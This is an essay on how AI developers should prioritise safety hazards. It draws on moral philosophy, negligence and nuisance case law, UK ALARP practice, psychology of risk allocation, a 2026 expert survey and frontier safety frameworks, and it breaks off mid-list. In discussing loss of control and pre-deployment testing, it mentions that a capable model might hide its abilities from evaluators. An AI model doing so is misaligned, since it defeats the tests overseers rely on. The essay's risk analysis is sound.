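Many philosophers hold that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing the same harm. In *Killing and Letting Die* (1984), Philippa Foot compares two rescues. In the first, we are driving to save five people from a rising tide and have to leave a person in danger elsewhere to die. In the second, that person is stuck on the road, and we can reach the five only by driving over him. One person dies and five live in both cases, but most people accept the first rescue and reject the second. Foot argues that the cases differ because in the second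 we would start the events that kill him, while in the first we would only allow other events to continue.

James Rachels, in *Active and Passive Euthanasia* (1975), argues that the distinction between killing and letting die has no moral importance in itself. He imagines one man who drowns his young cousin for an inheritance, and another who plans to do the same but finds the child already drowning and watches. The two seem equally wicked. However, both men have murderous motives and the second could easily have saved the child, so the distinction may still matter when helping would require a large sacrifice.

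Someone may refuse to lose both arms to save a stranger, but may not kill a stranger to save their own arms. Cullity's and Pummer's limits on how much people must sacrifice to help others therefore do little to excuse a developer from preventing hazards it creates. If withholding an unsafe model would lose a company $1 billion, the company must accept that loss as part of its duty not to endanger people, rather than as charity.

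Misuse complicates the developer's responsibility because a criminal's decision comes between the developer and the victim. Similarly, a shopkeeper who sells a knife to a stranger does not commit the stabbing that follows, but he bears some responsibility if the customer told him about the plan. With loss of control, the developer may be the only human wrongdoer. When two hazards have the same expected harm, this difference is some reason to start with the one the developer would cause more directly. It is a weak reason if the other hazard threatens many more people.

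### When imposing a risk is acceptable

A ban on doing harm can't extend to every risk of harm, since even a careful driver puts pedestrians in some danger. In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson presumes that each person has a right not to be exposed to risk by others. He argues that this right can be overridden only if the exposure is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to the advantage of the person at risk. Road traffic might qualify, because drivers endanger one another but also gain from being able to drive, and people who never drive still receive goods by road. A greater total benefit is not enough to override the right, because many small gains for some people could then justify putting one person in serious danger.

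An AI model could have a large net benefit and still fail Hansson's test. Suppose a model is worth $500 a year to each of 100 million users, or $50 billion in total, and gives each of the world's 8 billion people a 1 in 10 million chance of dying. At $10 million per life, the 800 expected deaths amount to a loss of $8 billion, far less than the gain. But 7.9 billion people bear the risk without using the model. The risk to each of them is valued at only about $1, so a modest benefit that reached them, such as cheaper medicine, might be enough compensation. Hansson would also want the wider system to be fair.

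Consent is hard to obtain for a risk that falls on everyone. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) imagines a taxi driver who asks his passengers whether he should jump a rising bridge, which would save five minutes but carry a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone in the car. The driver can ask each passenger, but an AI developer can't get a separate answer from everyone on Earth. If each person had a veto, no large project could go ahead, and if people have no veto, Hansson would not call the procedure informed consent, because nobody can opt out. Häggström concludes that AI companies need democratic consent from the population as a whole, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. A company can't supply that consent itself, however carefully it weighs the risks.

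### Negligence: the burden against the expected harm

Courts have to decide how much precaution people owe to those they endanger. The best-known formula comes from Judge Learned Hand's opinion in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), decided by the US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit. In January 1944, six barges broke loose from a New York pier, and a tanker's propeller made a hole in one of them, the *Anna C*. Two nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept the barge afloat. But its attendant had left the previous afternoon, so nobody noticed the leak, and it sank with its cargo of flour.

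Hand wrote that an owner's duty depends on the probability of an accident (P), the size of the injury (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). An owner who omits a precaution is liable if

B < P × L

The court held that the owner should have had an attendant aboard during daylight working hours, because the harbour was busy and crews were constantly moving barges. The owner therefore bore a third of the loss from the sinking. Hand put no figures into the formula and found no general rule for when an attendant's absence makes an owner liable.

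A developer could apply the same comparison to a cyber filter that costs $2 million a year. Without the filter, there is a 1 per cent chance each year that someone will use the model to do $500 million of damage, which is an expected harm of $5 million a year. If the filter would prevent 80 per cent of this harm, it is worth $4 million a year, and leaving it out would be negligent. If it would prevent only 30 per cent, it is worth $1.5 million, and the developer may leave it out.

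The formula does not include the owner's wealth or the number of other hazards. Ten such filters, each worth $4 million, would all pass the test, at a total cost of $20 million. A developer that had set aside $10 million could pay for only five, and would fail to take reasonable care against the other five hazards, however sensibly it chose which to address. If it could hire more specialists, it could not excuse this failure by counting the safety work that a filter displaces as part of the filter's burden.

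A developer can't excuse skipping a precaution by showing that its rivals skip it too. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1932 American case in which a tugboat owner breached its duty of care by not providing a working radio receiver, even though tugs commonly went without one. The court based its decision on how little a receiver cost compared with the lost cargo.

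### Hazards an occupier did not create

Courts make more allowance for limited means when a hazard arises on someone's land without their doing. The leading case is the Privy Council's *Goldman v Hargrave* (1966), an appeal from Australia. In February 1961, lightning set fire to a redgum tree on Goldman's land. He cleared the ground around it, sprayed the area with water and had the tree cut down the next day. He then let the fire burn itself out, although he could have extinguished it with water that evening or early the next morning. Three days after the tree was cut down, the wind rose, the temperature reached 105°F, and the fire spread to his neighbours' properties.

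The Privy Council held Goldman liable because he knew of the danger, could foresee what might happen and could easily have prevented it. But it held that the duty depends on what is reasonable to expect of the particular occupier. It reasoned that such a hazard has been "thrust upon him through no seeking or fault of his own", so a rule that required ruinous spending would be unjust. Less is therefore expected of a frail person than of a strong one, and a small landowner who does what he can and promptly asks his richer neighbour for help may have done enough.

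The English Court of Appeal adopted this approach in *Leakey v The National Trust* (1979), after earth from an unstable natural mound fell onto neighbouring houses. Lord Justice Megaw held that the owner's ability to pay is relevant when reducing a danger requires serious spending, but he wanted it assessed only broadly, without a detailed inquiry into anyone's finances. In his example of a stream that might flood a neighbour's land, the stream's owner should clear debris if that is simple. If only large and expensive works would help, the owner might fulfil his duty by letting the neighbours carry them out at their own expense or by sharing the cost fairly.

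This measured duty is not always lighter for a poor owner. In *Abbahall Ltd v Smee* (2002), Miss Smee owned the upper floors and roof of a London building and lived on state benefits. The roof leaked into the ground floor, which a company owned. The trial judge took her poverty into account and ordered her to pay a quarter of the repairs. The Court of Appeal raised her share to half, because the roof protected both owners and her means were irrelevant in such a case. Mr Justice Munby reasoned that if she really had no money, "she is choosing to live in a property she cannot afford", and she should move.

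These cases concern land and repair bills, so they don't settle what an AI developer owes. Their reasoning is still useful, because the courts allowed for an occupier's limited means on the ground that the occupier had not sought the hazard. A developer that trains a model has sought the hazard, usually for profit. If poverty did not excuse someone who merely kept a leaking roof, it is a poor moral excuse for a company that builds something dangerous and can't afford to make it safe. The allowance fits better when a developer discovers a danger someone else created, such as the flaw in the hospital's software.

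### "As low as reasonably practicable"

British safety law requires more than Hand's formula does. Many duties require an employer to reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable", and the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the workplace safety regulator, applies the same tests to duties to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* takes the test from *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949). The employer must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and is presumed to adopt a measure unless they show that these are grossly disproportionate to the risk.

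HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* turns this into arithmetic. A firm may omit a measure if its cost divided by its benefit is greater than a disproportion factor, which is a number above 1 that depends on, among other things, how severe the consequences would be and how often they would occur. Consider a measure that costs $12 million and lasts ten years. It halves a yearly 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident that would kill 100 people:

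- deaths prevented: 100 × 0.0005 × 10 = 0.5
- benefit at $10 million per life: $5 million
- cost divided by benefit: 12 ÷ 5 = 2.4

An ordinary cost-benefit test would reject the measure, because it costs more than twice what it is worth. With a disproportion factor of 3, the firm has to adopt it. If the measure cost $18 million, the ratio of cost to benefit would be 3.6 and the firm could leave it out. When calculating the cost, HSE also deducts any savings the measure brings the firm.

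HSE names two influences, severity and frequency, though it doesn't present them as a complete list. Neither depends on how rich the firm is. The ratio would still be 2.4 for a struggling firm, even if $12 million is a greater sacrifice for it than for a giant. The ratio also stays the same however many such measures there are, since twenty would cost $240 million and bring benefits of $100 million. A firm can't dismiss them merely because their total cost is large, unless doing all of them makes each one more expensive or less effective.

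Under the test, HSE expects firms to consider only reasonably foreseeable causes of harm, because it considers formally addressing every workplace hazard an excessive and largely useless burden. This excuses a developer from investigating remote possibilities, but not from addressing a hazard that its own safety framework describes.

The ALARP guidelines don't define how much disproportion counts as gross, according to HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, which suggests looking at what others did in comparable circumstances. Courts may be less strict than the regulator. In *Baker v Quantum Clothing* (2011), a case about deafness caused by noise, the UK Supreme Court ruled for the employers, and the two judges who relied on gross disproportion were in the minority, according to SHP's *legislation and proportionality reckoning with risk*. HSE wrote its guidance for its inspectors to use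 when an activity is so unusual that good practice does not yet exist or when there is a risk of disaster, as at a nuclear plant, and frontier AI arguably fits both descriptions.

For the largest hazards, the arithmetic no longer helps a developer choose among measures. Häggström calculates that a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. If each life is valued at $10 million and the total is multiplied by a factor of 3, a developer would have to spend up to $240 billion to remove that risk. Häggström distrusts calculations that multiply tiny probabilities by enormous losses, and he would not prohibit a release on this basis alone. But if this figure is even roughly right, developers could not afford to remove the risk and would have to consider not creating it.

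### Stopping instead of selecting

Choosing which hazards to address assumes that the activity will go ahead. The developer in the opening case can deal fully with two of its four hazards in ten weeks, or with all four in sixteen. For simplicity, let each untreated hazard carry a 1 per cent chance of disaster, let treatment reduce this to 0.1 per cent, and ignore the half-finished work on a third hazard. If the hazards are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is

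- about 2.2 per cent if the developer treats two and releases on time
- about 0.4 per cent if it treats all four and releases six weeks late

If the highest tolerable risk is 0.5 per cent, all six ways of choosing two hazards are unacceptable, and the developer should delay the release. It could also scale back the activity by removing a dangerous ability from the model or releasing the model only to vetted customers. Vetting would probably reduce misuse more than loss of control. If sixteen weeks of work could not bring the total risk below the limit, the developer should not release the model. Delaying the release won't remove a danger that arises during training.

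Someone has to set the limit and decide what it covers. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom Häggström discusses, would accept up to a 2 per cent chance that AI development causes human extinction, partly because AI might save people from other threats. Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each model separately. If each release carried a 2 per cent risk, extinction would be more likely than survival after 35 releases. To keep the total risk at 2 per cent, each of the 35 could carry a risk of only about 0.06 per cent.

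Häggström puts the burden of proof on developers, who should show before deployment that the risk is small. He doubts that current testing can show this, because no finite set of tests covers every situation a model will encounter, and a capable model might hide its abilities. A strict burden of proof could therefore stop development for a long time, even if the true risk were low. His own estimate that present risks are well into double-digit percentages is as hard to verify as a developer's assurance that they are tiny. Still, the people at risk did not choose the uncertainty, which is a good reason to make the developer bear more of its consequences.

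### The case for carrying on

Delaying a model's release also leads to deaths if the model would have saved lives. A model that speeds up medical research enough to save 100,000 people a year would save about 11,500 in six weeks. If each disaster in the example would kill a million people, the extra six weeks of safety work would prevent about 18,000 expected deaths, so waiting would save more lives. If the model would save 200,000 people a year, waiting would lead to about 23,000 deaths, so releasing it on time would save more.

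Anyone who thinks doing harm is worse than allowing it will want the benefits to exceed the harm by a wide margin. The victims of a disaster would die because of the developer's model, whereas the patients would die of diseases the developer did not cause. Under Hansson's condition, the people at risk should also be among those who benefit. The patients' deaths still matter, and a developer that delays a useful model for a negligible reduction in risk makes a serious mistake.

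A developer may also argue that its rivals would continue without it. The strength of this argument depends on whether the developer's model would replace a rival's or be released alongside it. Suppose the rival's model carries a 3 per cent risk and the developer's carries 2.2 per cent. If the rival would release its model only if the developer withdrew, withdrawing would raise the risk by 0.8 percentage points. But if the rival will release its model anyway, the developer's release adds almost 2.2 points. A developer that uses this argument should therefore have evidence that its model would replace a more dangerous one. It should also support binding rules for all developers, since it claims that only competition prevents it from stopping.

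The rivalry argument is closely related to the idea of marginal risk, which is the danger that one more model adds to a world that already contains others. Marginal risk is often the right way to judge a safeguard, because a filter that blocks facts available in any library prevents little harm. But critics object when developers use it to decide whether a release is acceptable. They compare this to a virus laboratory excusing its poor security because another laboratory is just as careless.

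One argument is that each company's share of the risk is significant because only a few companies build the most capable models. If the total risk is 20 per cent and ten companies contribute equally, each adds about 2 points. Small increases also accumulate. If ten companies each add 1 point a month, the total rises by 10 points a month. Each new model becomes part of the baseline for judging the next, so a company can stay within any limit on a single increase by taking smaller steps.

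When one disaster would be enough to kill everyone, marginal risks can leave out most of the danger. If three developers each have an independent 50 per cent chance of causing such a disaster, the total risk is 87.5 per cent. Without any one of them it would be 75 per cent, so each adds only 12.5 points. Together these add up to 37.5 points, which leaves 50 points of risk attributed to no one, although the whole risk would disappear if all three stopped. Marginal risk correctly predicts how much one developer would reduce the danger by stopping alone, but it is a bad standard for the industry. The court in *Carroll Towing* faced a smaller version of this problem and divided the loss from the sinking among the three companies at fault.

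### What AI liability adds

Tort law, which lets injured people sue for compensation, already gives developers a reason to reduce the hazards they create. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024), van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung argue that under American law developers owe a duty of reasonable care to everyone they foreseeably put at risk. A developer could plausibly be liable if it released a model without properly checking for misuse and a criminal used the model to write a destructive computer worm. Companies' own warnings about misuse make it harder for them to claim that such harm was unforeseeable.

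Courts also impose strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a populated area. People who carry out these activities are liable for the resulting harm even if they took every reasonable precaution. Frontier AI might one day qualify, but judges rarely add new activities to this category.

When van der Merwe and colleagues wrote in May 2024, there was little if any case law on companies that develop general-purpose models. Courts had yet to define those companies' duty of care or decide when a criminal's misuse relieves the developer of liability. It was also unclear whether AI systems would count as products, and so be subject to product liability rules. Later rulings may have answered some of these questions, and the answers may differ between states. A proposed EU AI Liability Directive would have addressed some of the same issues, but the EU abandoned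 it in early 2025, as Kierans and colleagues note.

Liability can also distort a developer's choice among hazards. A company worth $100 billion can't pay more than that, so if it takes a 1 per cent chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, its expected loss is at most $1 billion, while the expected harm is $10 billion. The US Price-Anderson Act creates a similar gap for the nuclear industry by capping liability for radiological damage at the maximum insurance the industry can get. Victims of an AI system may also be unable to prove which model harmed them, and damage to elections or public debate rarely counts as a physical injury or a loss of property. A developer that ranked its hazards by legal exposure would therefore tend to prioritise preventing cyberattacks with identifiable victims over preventing mass manipulation and loss of control. This is one reason van der Merwe and colleagues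 would choose safety regulation over tort law if they could have only one.

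## Experiments and surveys on how people rank risks

Even without legal pressure, the people who divide a developer's safety budget may misjudge where it would prevent the most harm. In psychology experiments on how people choose among threats to life and health, many participants favoured options that saved the same number of lives as the alternatives, or fewer. None of these experiments involved AI, so they are better evidence of which mistakes are possible than of how often a developer's managers make them.

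### Removing one risk completely

Baron, Gowda and Kunreuther (1993), in *Attitudes toward managing hazardous waste*, surveyed about 430 people by post. They were legislators, judges, environmentalists, economists, specialists in hazardous waste, and chief executives of oil and chemical companies. One question described two cities where leaking landfills cause 8 and 4 cases of cancer a year. Funds were limited, and respondents had to rank three plans:

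| Plan | Cases left in the larger city | Cases left in the smaller city | Cases prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partly clean up both landfills | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Completely clean up the smaller city's landfill and partly clean up the other | 6 or 7 | 0 | 6 or 5 |
| Concentrate on the larger city's landfill and partly clean up the other | 3 | 3 | 6 |

Half the respondents saw a version in which the complete cleanup prevented only five cases. Although this was the worst plan, 42 per cent of them did not rank it last, and 11 per cent ranked it first. Baron and colleagues call this preference zero-risk bias and cite two other studies that found it. Economists and waste specialists showed the bias least.

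The bias seems fairly mild. Someone who answered at random would have a two-in-three chance of not ranking the worst plan last, so carelessness could explain part of the 42 per cent. When all three plans prevented six cases, only 18 per cent put the complete cleanup first. Response rates ranged from 9 to 45 per cent across the groups, so the figures may not represent those professions.

Removing a risk completely can bring an extra benefit. A developer that takes a dangerous feature out of its model no longer has to test or monitor that feature, and should count the hours saved. But there is no general reason to eliminate one extinction risk before starting on another. In the earlier example of two independent 50 per cent risks, removing one raises the chance of survival to 50 per cent, while halving both raises it to 56 per cent (0.75 × 0.75).

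Another survey question described a company that had broken the rules on waste disposal, although its waste was harmless. For the same money, the company could clean up either its own waste or a dangerous site left by a company that had gone out of business. Of the respondents, 51 per cent preferred to make it clean up its own waste. Some may have wanted to punish it, and Baron and colleagues note that the law has a similar preference, possibly for good reason. A developer has a special duty to address hazards it creates, but that duty is a poor reason to have specialists fix a harmless flaw in its own model when they could fix a dangerous one in software that hospitals use.

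### The proportion saved and the number saved

People also tend to value saving a given number of lives less when more lives are at risk. In *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*, Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues (1996) asked 162 students whether a small country should send a water-purification plane to refugee camps in Zaire. The plane would keep about 1,500 sick people alive each day whatever the size of the camp. Its water would meet 45 per cent of the need in a camp of 11,000 people, but only 2 per cent in a camp of 250,000.

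The students rated the plane's benefit at 6.46 out of 8 for the small camps and 4.54 for the large ones. They chose to send it to small camps 93 per cent of the time and to large ones 59 per cent. These figures exclude students who wrongly believed that the plane would save more people in a small camp.

The students marked down large camps by about as much when other donors already met 93 per cent of the need as when the camps had almost no other supplies. This suggests that their preference didn't come from a sensible concern such as the danger of a riot when aid workers bring a little water to a huge, desperate crowd, since that danger should be greatest in large camps where supplies are scarcest.

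In another experiment, 165 students considered treatments for three diseases that killed 15,000, 160,000 and 290,000 people a year. They had to say how many lives each treatment must save to deserve $10 million. About 65 per cent required more lives for the more common diseases, with median answers of 9,000, 60,000 and 100,000. Another 28 per cent gave the same number for all three diseases, with a median of 100.

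The same students did much better when they could compare the results directly. The researchers told them that the treatments would save 10,000, 15,000 and 20,000 lives respectively, and asked them to rank the three. More than 60 per cent ranked them by the number saved, and about 16 per cent by the proportion saved. (The shares reported for this task add up to more than 100 per cent, so they are approximate.)

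Later work supports the basic finding. *Compassion fade and the challenge of environmental conservation* lists two other studies in which people became less willing to help a fixed number of victims as the total in need grew. Slovic (2024), in *Valuing life*, still holds that people value a life less when it is one of many in danger.

This bias matters only when a developer's hazards differ in expected harm. If they are equal, the measure that removes the largest proportion of its hazard also removes the most harm. Suppose instead that one team can block 80 per cent of a hazard with an expected harm of 50 units, and another can block 10 per cent of a hazard with an expected harm of 1,000. The first result sounds better, but it prevents 40 units of harm and the second prevents 100. Managers who read the teams' reports on different days could easily miss this, so they should compare the amounts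 of harm prevented side by side.

### How the list divides the hazards

When people divide money among the items on a list, they tend to split it too evenly, so the amount each item gets depends on how the items happen to be grouped. Psychologists call this partition dependence. *How subjective grouping of options influences choice and allocation* (Fox, Ratner and Lieb, 2005) found it when people divided money among beneficiaries and when they chose from menus. The effect was weaker among people with relevant experience or strong preferences.

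In one task used to study the effect, people divide financial aid among families grouped by income. An even split across the brackets gives poor families more in total when low incomes are divided into several brackets than when they share one. Williams (2020) reports that the brackets heavily influenced people even when they were trying to allocate the aid by need.

This result has held up well. Xing, Williams and colleagues (2020) tried to repeat the experiment in *Partition Dependence in Financial Aid Distribution to Income Categories*. According to Williams, they found the effect even though their procedure emphasised how arbitrary the brackets were, and it remained strong when participants could see both ways of drawing the brackets. A warning may therefore not be enough to prevent the effect.

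Partition dependence is less reliable in other tasks. Zax, Bass and colleagues ran three experiments with 300 participants, who chose sweets from several bowls, and found no clear evidence that how the sweets were grouped affected the choices. They do not question partition dependence in general, and dividing a safety budget is more like dividing aid than choosing sweets.

Suppose that the developer in the opening case divides its 300 specialist-weeks evenly among whatever hazards are on its list:

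| How the list groups the hazards | Biological misuse | Cyberattack | Mass manipulation | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four separate hazards | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| Cyberattack split into attacks on hospitals, power grids and banks | 50 | 150 | 50 | 50 |
| Biological misuse and cyberattack combined as "misuse" | 50 | 50 | 100 | 100 |

Under an even split, cyberattack gets between 50 and 150 weeks depending on how the list is written, although the danger is the same. Real managers would probably adjust the even split, so the differences would be smaller, but whoever writes the list may still influence the budget without intending to.

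A developer that compares marginal returns avoids the problem, because splitting a hazard into three doesn't change what another week of work on it would achieve. If managers have to rely on judgement, two groups could divide the budget separately, using lists that group the hazards differently. Any hazard whose share differs a lot between the two budgets should be reviewed.

### What poor allocation can cost

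Baron and colleagues give an example where better priorities might have saved many lives. In 1990, the US Environmental Protection Agency argued that reducing radon, a natural radioactive gas that collects in homes, does more for health per dollar than cleaning up hazardous waste. Waste cleanup still received considerably more money, and one estimate put its eventual cost at $750 billion.

*Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Cost-Effectiveness* (1995), by Tammy Tengs and colleagues, is the best-known broader comparison. It collected published estimates for 587 measures in the United States. The median cost per year of life saved was $19,000 for medical measures, $48,000 for injury prevention and $2.8 million for controls on toxic substances. In 1996, Tengs and John Graham estimated that the country could save about 60,000 more lives a year by moving money among 185 such measures,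 without spending more.

Critics, including the legal scholar Lisa Heinzerling, objected that many of the expensive environmental rules in the data had never taken effect, so they were not examples of wasted money. A cost per year of life saved also leaves out non-fatal illness and damage to nature, which controls on toxic substances may prevent. Psychological bias may not explain the differences either, since agencies work under separate laws and cannot easily transfer money to one another. An AI developer can move specialists between hazards more easily, but has no comparable figures for what its safety measures achieve.

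### The 2026 survey of AI experts

When data are missing, a developer may turn to expert opinion. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries to rate 24 AI risks. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them.

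MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* recruited experts from a database, through nominations by other participants, through professional networks and by letting experts volunteer. Of the 826 people invited from the database or after a nomination, 163 took part. Participants needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial research contributions. The panel included university researchers, policymakers, staff of the British and Korean AI safety institutes and risk managers from large companies. Only nine participants said they worked for a frontier AI company.

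For each risk, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, at least $100 billion in losses, or similarly grave harm in another area, such as the global collapse of democracy. They did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", companies and governments add no new measures against AI risks, and under "pragmatic mitigations" they make cost-effective efforts to reduce them.

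These were the five risks with the highest average severity under business as usual:

| Risk | Average severity | Probability of catastrophe (95% interval) | Probability with mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
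| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% |

Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10 per cent probability of catastrophe by 2030. With pragmatic mitigations, average severity fell by only 0.36 to 0.53 points, and every risk still had a probability of at least 5 per cent. Five risks stayed above 10 per cent: the three shown in the table, environmental harm (12 per cent), and inequality and unemployment (11 per cent).

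These ratings barely separate the most serious risks, since the top five differ by 0.05 points in average severity and most of their probability intervals overlap heavily. The order also depends on the question asked. When all the experts each chose the three risks that most concerned them, competitive dynamics and false information dropped out of the top five, and overreliance on AI rose from twentieth to eighth.

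### Why the ratings are so close

Some of the closeness between the ratings may be real, because several of the risks overlap. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon plausibly belongs under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks". Two categories that include many of the same disasters should get similar ratings. The 24 probabilities also shouldn't be added together, because that would count some disasters more than once.

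The severity scale also hides large differences, the same weakness that makes risk matrices unreliable. Each step up the scale adds one point but can multiply the number of deaths by a thousand or more. Suppose one risk is equally likely to kill 10 people (level 3) or 10,000 (level 4), and another has a 75 per cent chance of killing 10 and a 25 per cent chance of killing a million (counted here as level 5). Both have an average severity of 3.5, but the second has about 50 times as many expected deaths.

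The definition of catastrophe also covers a wide range of harm. If each life is valued at $10 million, a million deaths are equivalent to a loss of $10 trillion, a hundred times the financial threshold. The results would not distinguish a 12 per cent chance of a costly wave of cybercrime from a 12 per cent chance of human extinction. Saeri and colleagues accept that their thresholds may not be equivalent and that experts may have pictured different kinds of harm.

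The five levels may themselves have influenced the answers. *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* reports that people's probability estimates drift towards an even spread over the categories they are given, which here is 20 per cent per level. An expert who thinks a catastrophe has a 2 per cent chance but spreads a third of her points evenly across the levels will report 8 per cent. If everyone did this, low probabilities would rise and the risks would look more alike. The drift couldn't explain why two risks are slightly above 20 per cent under business as usual. Giving some experts a scale with more levels would help to show how large the effect is.

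Selection may also have raised the ratings, because experts rated only the risks they claimed to know about, and people often specialise in a danger because they think it is serious. Each risk therefore had a different panel, and the number who claimed expertise ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than forecasters with good records do. Participants in forecasting tournaments put the chance of a much larger AI catastrophe, with 800 million deaths, at 0.01 to 0.35 per cent by 2030. The two definitions of catastrophe are too different for a direct comparison, but the gap between the estimates is a reason for caution about the experts' absolute figures.

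Averages can also hide disagreement. If half the experts gave biological weapons a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe and manipulation 2 per cent, and the other half gave the reverse, both risks would average 11 per cent, even though every expert thought one was ten times as likely as the other to cause a catastrophe. The panel disagreed most about the probability of catastrophes, so a developer should look at the spread of individual answers before treating two hazards as tied.

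A survey's format can affect its ratings. AI welfare was one of the 24 risks, but the scale had no column for harm to AI systems, and experts found it hard to express their views in the available categories. Saeri and colleagues warn against reading its low ratings as a judgement that it is unimportant.

### From severity to spending

Saeri and colleagues did not ask how well particular measures work or what they cost, so a developer can't use their ratings to choose between measures. The difference between the two scenarios is only a rough substitute for that information. The probability of catastrophe fell by about 10 percentage points for both dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics, which was less than half of the initial probability for the first and more than half for the second. Higher probabilities also have more room to fall, and experts may have imagined different policies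 when they read "pragmatic mitigations". The mitigation scenario included efforts by governments and whole industries, so one developer could not achieve the same reduction alone.

The small changes in average severity should not discourage a developer either. For weapons and cyberattacks, the probability of catastrophe fell from 21 to 12 per cent. If each catastrophe would kill a million people, that fall would prevent 90,000 expected deaths, even though it changes average severity by less than half a point.

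The experts were clearer about who should act. For nearly all the risks, they gave developers of general-purpose AI and governance bodies a high or primary share of the responsibility. A developer therefore can't use the survey to argue that most of the risks are someone else's responsibility, but the ratings are too similar across risks to help it choose which ones to address.

Saeri and colleagues suggest a further Delphi study on how effective and practical different measures are. A developer could run a small version by asking the same specialists to estimate how much harm another ten specialist-weeks of work on each hazard would prevent. The estimates would be in expected deaths or another common unit, with a range for uncertainty. If the ranges for two hazards overlap almost completely, the developer would have much better grounds for treating them as tied than two severity scores of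 3.49 provide.

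## What AI developers have done

### How product teams rank risks

People who build AI products seem to rank risks mainly by what could go wrong for the product rather than by how much harm another week of work would prevent. The most direct evidence comes from *The Perils of Agency*, the interview study in which 9 of 35 people cited time pressure. All 35 worked at IBM on products built around AI agents (systems that use tools and take actions with little supervision). Before the interviews, they rated how relevant various risks were to their own products. The researchers then asked each person to rank five randomly chosen relevant risks and explain the order.

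A risk got higher priority when it threatened the product's success. Fourteen people gave priority to risks that would make the agent worse at its task, 13 to risks that would put users off, 12 to serious failures after release, 11 to breaches of regulations, and 9 to risks that affected clients' concerns or current business goals. One person gave low priority to the risk that the agent would exploit users' trust, because the issue was "much longer along the road map". Harms less directly tied to the product, such as lost jobs, received little attention.

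Some people ranked a risk higher if nobody fully understood how to fix it, and lower if the fix looked simple. A team that followed this rule strictly would leave its cheapest and most effective safeguards until last, whereas ranking measures by the harm they prevent per unit of cost would put those safeguards first. The rule makes more sense if the team starts by finding out what would work.

Asked what held safety work back, 22 of the 35 interviewees mentioned the engineering work involved. Safeguards complicate systems that are already complex, and someone has to keep updating them as attacks change. Twelve people said that safeguards made agents less useful, ten that they competed with business priorities, and six that they needed extra computing or money. Fifteen had limited control over some risks, because another team had built the component or because they considered the risk someone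 else's job. These figures show how many people raised each problem, not how large it was, and nobody checked whether the interviewees lacked the resources for the safeguards they skipped.

The study covers one company and relies on what people said about their own work. The researchers recruited people who had already dealt with risks, so the participants were probably more safety-conscious than average. IBM's product teams also don't face some of the choices that a frontier developer does, such as whether to stop training a model that might be able to attack computer networks. The evidence on those choices comes from what frontier developers have published and done.

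### Which hazards the frameworks name

Frontier developers set many of their priorities in frontier safety frameworks, their published rules on which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they do when a model has them. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compares the frameworks of twelve companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Typically, a company works out how a model could contribute to a disaster, identifies the abilities the model would need, and sets a capability threshold for each. Reaching a threshold triggers stronger safeguards. Nine of the twelve companies also give conditions for halting a release, and eight for halting development.

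A hazard with no threshold triggers none of these measures, however serious it is, so deciding which hazards get thresholds is a way of allocating safety resources. The table below compares OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework Version 2* (2025), Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the framework that Google DeepMind (2025) published in September, and the EU's code of practice.

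| Hazard | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Cyberattack | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Mass manipulation | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Loss of control | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Automated AI research | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not separately |

Only Google DeepMind and the EU code name all four of the hazards in the opening case.

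OpenAI has the most explicit test for including a hazard in its risk framework. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, the possible harm must be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible. A slow, reversible harm to a billion people would therefore fail the test. OpenAI also has research categories for possible future hazards, which it studies without applying the full framework.

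The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracked persuasion as a hazard, but the current version no longer lists it. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, accepts that many aspects of persuasion need a response from society as a whole, but argues that this doesn't excuse OpenAI from doing its part. Manipulation does appear in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document written to meet regulatory obligations. That framework has risk tiers for cyber offence, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the same four areas as the EU code. Regulation can apparently lead a company to restore a hazard it had removed from its list.

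Anthropic selects hazards by severity. Its policy covers only catastrophic risks, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems, and the company wants to keep it focused on the ones it prioritises most. It sets four thresholds:

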